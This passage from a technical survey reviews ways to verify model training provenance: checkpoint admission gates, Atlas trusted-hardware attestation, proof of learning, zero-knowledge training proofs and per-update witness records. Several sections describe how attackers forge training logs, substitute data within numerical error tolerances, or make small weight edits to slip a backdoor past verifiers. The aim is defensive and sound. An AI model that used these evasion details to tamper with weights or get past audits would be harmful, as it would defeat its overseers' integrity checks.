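Tan and colleagues propose a gate in front of each training, fine-tuning or deployment environment. Before a checkpoint enters, the gate checks the signed claims about how it was made and whether they apply to its exact digest. It also checks whether the checkpoint's file format could run hidden code when someone loads it. The gate then allows, blocks or quarantines the checkpoint and records why. A checkpoint with missing provenance stays in quarantine until someone supplies the evidence or repackages the file.

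Such a gate would be a sensible place for MyModel to compare digests and enforce the list of permitted stages. It would block weights that were edited in storage before the check, but the training code would still have to hash the file when loading it to catch later edits. The gate can't detect an edit made during a run, because the claims match the edited weights.

Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on malicious files from Hugging Face, backdoored checkpoints, and a reconstruction of an attack on PyTorch's dependencies. They also want to measure how much work quarantine creates for staff, which could determine whether companies keep the gate switched on.

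*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) presents a related gate that determines whether earlier test results still apply to a new version of a model. In tests, it blocked eight of nine kinds of manipulation or fault, missing only a change to an input that nobody had listed. A gate that mainly checked signatures blocked three.

Researchers looked for unlisted inputs in 714 public projects that use Data Version Control, a tool that reruns a pipeline stage only when one of its listed inputs changes. In 31% of the projects, the tool would at some point have reused an old result even though the stage's code or settings had changed. The researchers checked 40 of these cases by hand and confirmed an unlisted input in 36. Automatically adding imported code to the lists reduced the share of affected commits from 3.3% to 0.4%.

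Public projects may be less careful than a company training an expensive model, but the result should still concern anyone who relies on a chain of digests. Comparing digests checks only the listed files, and an edited checkpoint can enter a run by another path.

### Atlas and trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer whose memory is closed to other programs and to the machine's administrators. The hardware can also sign a measurement of the code running inside. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system from Intel Labs that uses these environments for model training:

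1. Software called an attestation client hashes every file that enters a stage and has a verification service compare it with known good values.
2. The stage runs inside the trusted environment, while the client records changes to the weights and settings.
3. The client signs a record of the stage with a key from the trusted environment. The record includes the hashes of the inputs and outputs.
4. The record also includes a hash of each verified input's own record, so a verifier can trace the model back through every earlier stage.
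5. The records go into a log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

Atlas would detect an edit in storage, as an ordinary digest comparison would. It would also record the employee's editing job, but the verifier would still have to specify which stages are allowed. Spoczynski and colleagues suggest in-toto, a framework that can check whether the expected people carried out the expected steps in the right order.

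Atlas improves on Build L3 most during the training run. SLSA leaves the verifier to judge whether to trust the platform's administrators, whereas Atlas's trusted environment makes it harder for malicious administrators to reach the weights. The client hashes every file that enters the run, so a finished checkpoint planted in the resume folder would appear in the record without a valid history. Measuring the code would expose a secret step that edits the weights before they are hashed. If the approved training code contained the harmful step, Atlas would record it, but someone would have to read the code to find it.

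In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. The researchers tested it by fine-tuning a model that ranks search results and BERT, an early and fairly small language model. They base their argument for Atlas's security on its design and don't report trying to attack it.

These results don't yet apply to a large training run. The prototype protects data moving between the main processor and a GPU, but its trusted environment doesn't extend to the GPU, where most of the training happens. Atlas leaves support for training across several machines to future work. It also excludes physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing.

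### Repeating parts of a run

Another way to show that training produced the weights is to let someone repeat part of it. Researchers introduced this method, called proof of learning, in 2021, mainly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. As *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) explains, the trainer keeps the dataset, copies of the weights saved at regular intervals, and a list of the examples used in each interval. A verifier starts from one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next, and checks that the resulting weights are close to those in that next copy.

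If someone edited MyModel's weights just before the output was hashed, a verifier who repeated the training from the previous saved copy would get different weights and so detect the edit.

This works only if the log is genuine. The same paper describes an attack in which the attacker starts with the finished weights and invents all the intermediate ones. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) classes this as forging in reverse, because the attacker makes up the intermediate weights first and then the data and training algorithm to fit them. Proof of learning assumes that forging a log takes at least as much work as training the model. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) challenges that assumption. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), later research found false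 proofs that took little effort to make, and a robust version of proof of learning is still an open problem.

A forger can also start from a dishonest initial model. When a run begins with an existing model, verifiers commonly check whether that model has its own proof. SLSA recommends the same recursive check for dependencies, and the same difficulty arises if the earlier model has no proof.

Proof of training data sets a stricter standard than proof of learning, which has to resist only forgers who use less computing power than the original run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) requires proof of training data to resist any forger whose attack is computationally feasible. One defence is to have the trainer commit to the order of the examples before the run starts, so that nobody can later choose examples to fit an invented training path.

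A company could commit to a complete list of training examples before MyModel's pretraining, but not easily before its reinforcement learning. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* points out that in some forms of reinforcement learning the data doesn't exist beforehand. The model produces its answers during the run.

### Why repeated training gives different weights

Repeating even a single honest training step may not reproduce the recorded weights exactly. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference by loading each saved checkpoint, training on the recorded batch of examples, and calculating the distance between the new weights and the recorded ones. Because each test starts from a saved checkpoint, the differences can't build up over the whole run.

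The main cause is auto-tuning, in which the software tries several ways of doing a calculation, each with slightly different rounding, and picks the fastest. The table shows the largest errors for a small image-recognition network on two GPU models.

| | Same GPU model | Different GPU model |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-tuning on | About 10⁻⁸ | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Auto-tuning off | 0 | About 10⁻⁶ |

A verifier can therefore do an exact check if it has the same hardware and software and turns auto-tuning off. Otherwise it has to allow some error, and choosing the limit is difficult. A verifier who sees errors of 10⁻⁸ on one GPU might set the limit there and reject an honest trainer who used another GPU, because the error between the two can reach 10⁻⁶. Baluta and colleagues, whose work Suliman and colleagues discuss, would accept no error, which is safer but excludes any verifier without access to the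 original type of machine.

The limit matters because forgers try to keep their errors within it. In a data forging attack, a trainer replaces a batch in the log with different examples that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way. When Suliman and colleagues replaced whole batches, the resulting errors were at least 10,000 times larger than natural errors at two common levels of numerical precision. With bfloat16, a less precise number format, they were about 100 times larger. But when only one example in a batch of 100 was replaced, bfloat16 errors were sometimes no larger than natural ones.

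These experiments used networks with fewer than six million weights, so the figures may differ for a large language model. They also tested false data rather than direct edits to weights. An attacker who edits weights could try to stay within the limit by making many tiny changes. If the verifier accepts an error of *ε* at each step, the changes over *n* steps could add up to *nε*, assuming later training neither amplifies nor undoes them. With a limit of 10⁻⁶ and 100,000 steps, the total could reach 0.1. The experiments did not test whether a shift of that size could implant a backdoor.

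### Proofs without repetition

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince an auditor that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights or making the auditor repeat it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training update from audits that cover only a property of the result. One such audit shows that a checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. The amount of computation it needs doesn't depend on the length of the training run.

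The two are easy to confuse because researchers call both proofs of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that takes a commitment to the weights, a set of test texts and a claimed value. The proof would be valid even if someone had edited the weights, as long as the edited model still reached that value. Like other ordinary tests, this kind of audit would probably miss a backdoor.

Proving that each update was computed correctly would rule out edits to the weights during the run, but these proofs take a lot of computation. Fine-tuning with an adapter is the easiest place to start because it changes few weights.

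### A record of every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine a chain of digests with occasional repetition. Their system applies the comparison between MyModel's four runs to every update within a run:

1. Before an update, the system records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the batch of data.
2. After the update, it records new fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state.
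3. It then decides at random whether to repeat the update. The trainer can't predict the choice, because it depends on the fingerprints already recorded.
4. It signs the record and links it to the previous one.

The system repeats updates on the trainer's own machines during the run, which avoids differences between GPU models. A verifier checks that the state after each update matches the state before the next, that the repeated updates gave the right results, and that the released checkpoint appears in the chain.

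Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the largest test, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. With 1% of updates repeated, it almost always detected added, removed or substituted data in amounts large enough for a realistic poisoning attack. An older statistical method, which looks for signs that a model has recently memorised its stated data, was much worse at detecting additions, because a model can memorise all the stated data and still have learned from other data.

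The system is less reliable against direct edits to the weights. If someone changes the weights between two updates, the fingerprints no longer match. But an attacker could make the change during an update, before the next fingerprint is taken, and then only repeating that update would expose it. If the system repeats a random fraction *p* of the updates, the chance that it misses all *k* false updates is (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. When it repeats 1% of updates, an attacker who needs 500 false updates has less than a 1% chance of going undetected, but one who needs only one has a 99% chance. Poisoned data usually affects many updates, whereas a direct edit may need only one. Repeating more updates would improve detection but take more compute.

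The trainer also runs the recording software, so the system has to prevent the trainer from tampering with it. The practical version disguises the software's code and assumes that an attacker can't copy or alter it. This protection is weaker than the separation between tenant and control plane at Build L3. A company could combine the two by running the recording software in the control plane, but Liu and Sharma didn't test this.

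Finally, the verifier must know the complete state that training started from. This is simple for MyModel's pretraining, which starts from random weights. For each of the other three runs, the verifier needs the previous run's final checkpoint and a reason to trust it. The checkpoint must include the optimizer's state if the next run continues from that state.
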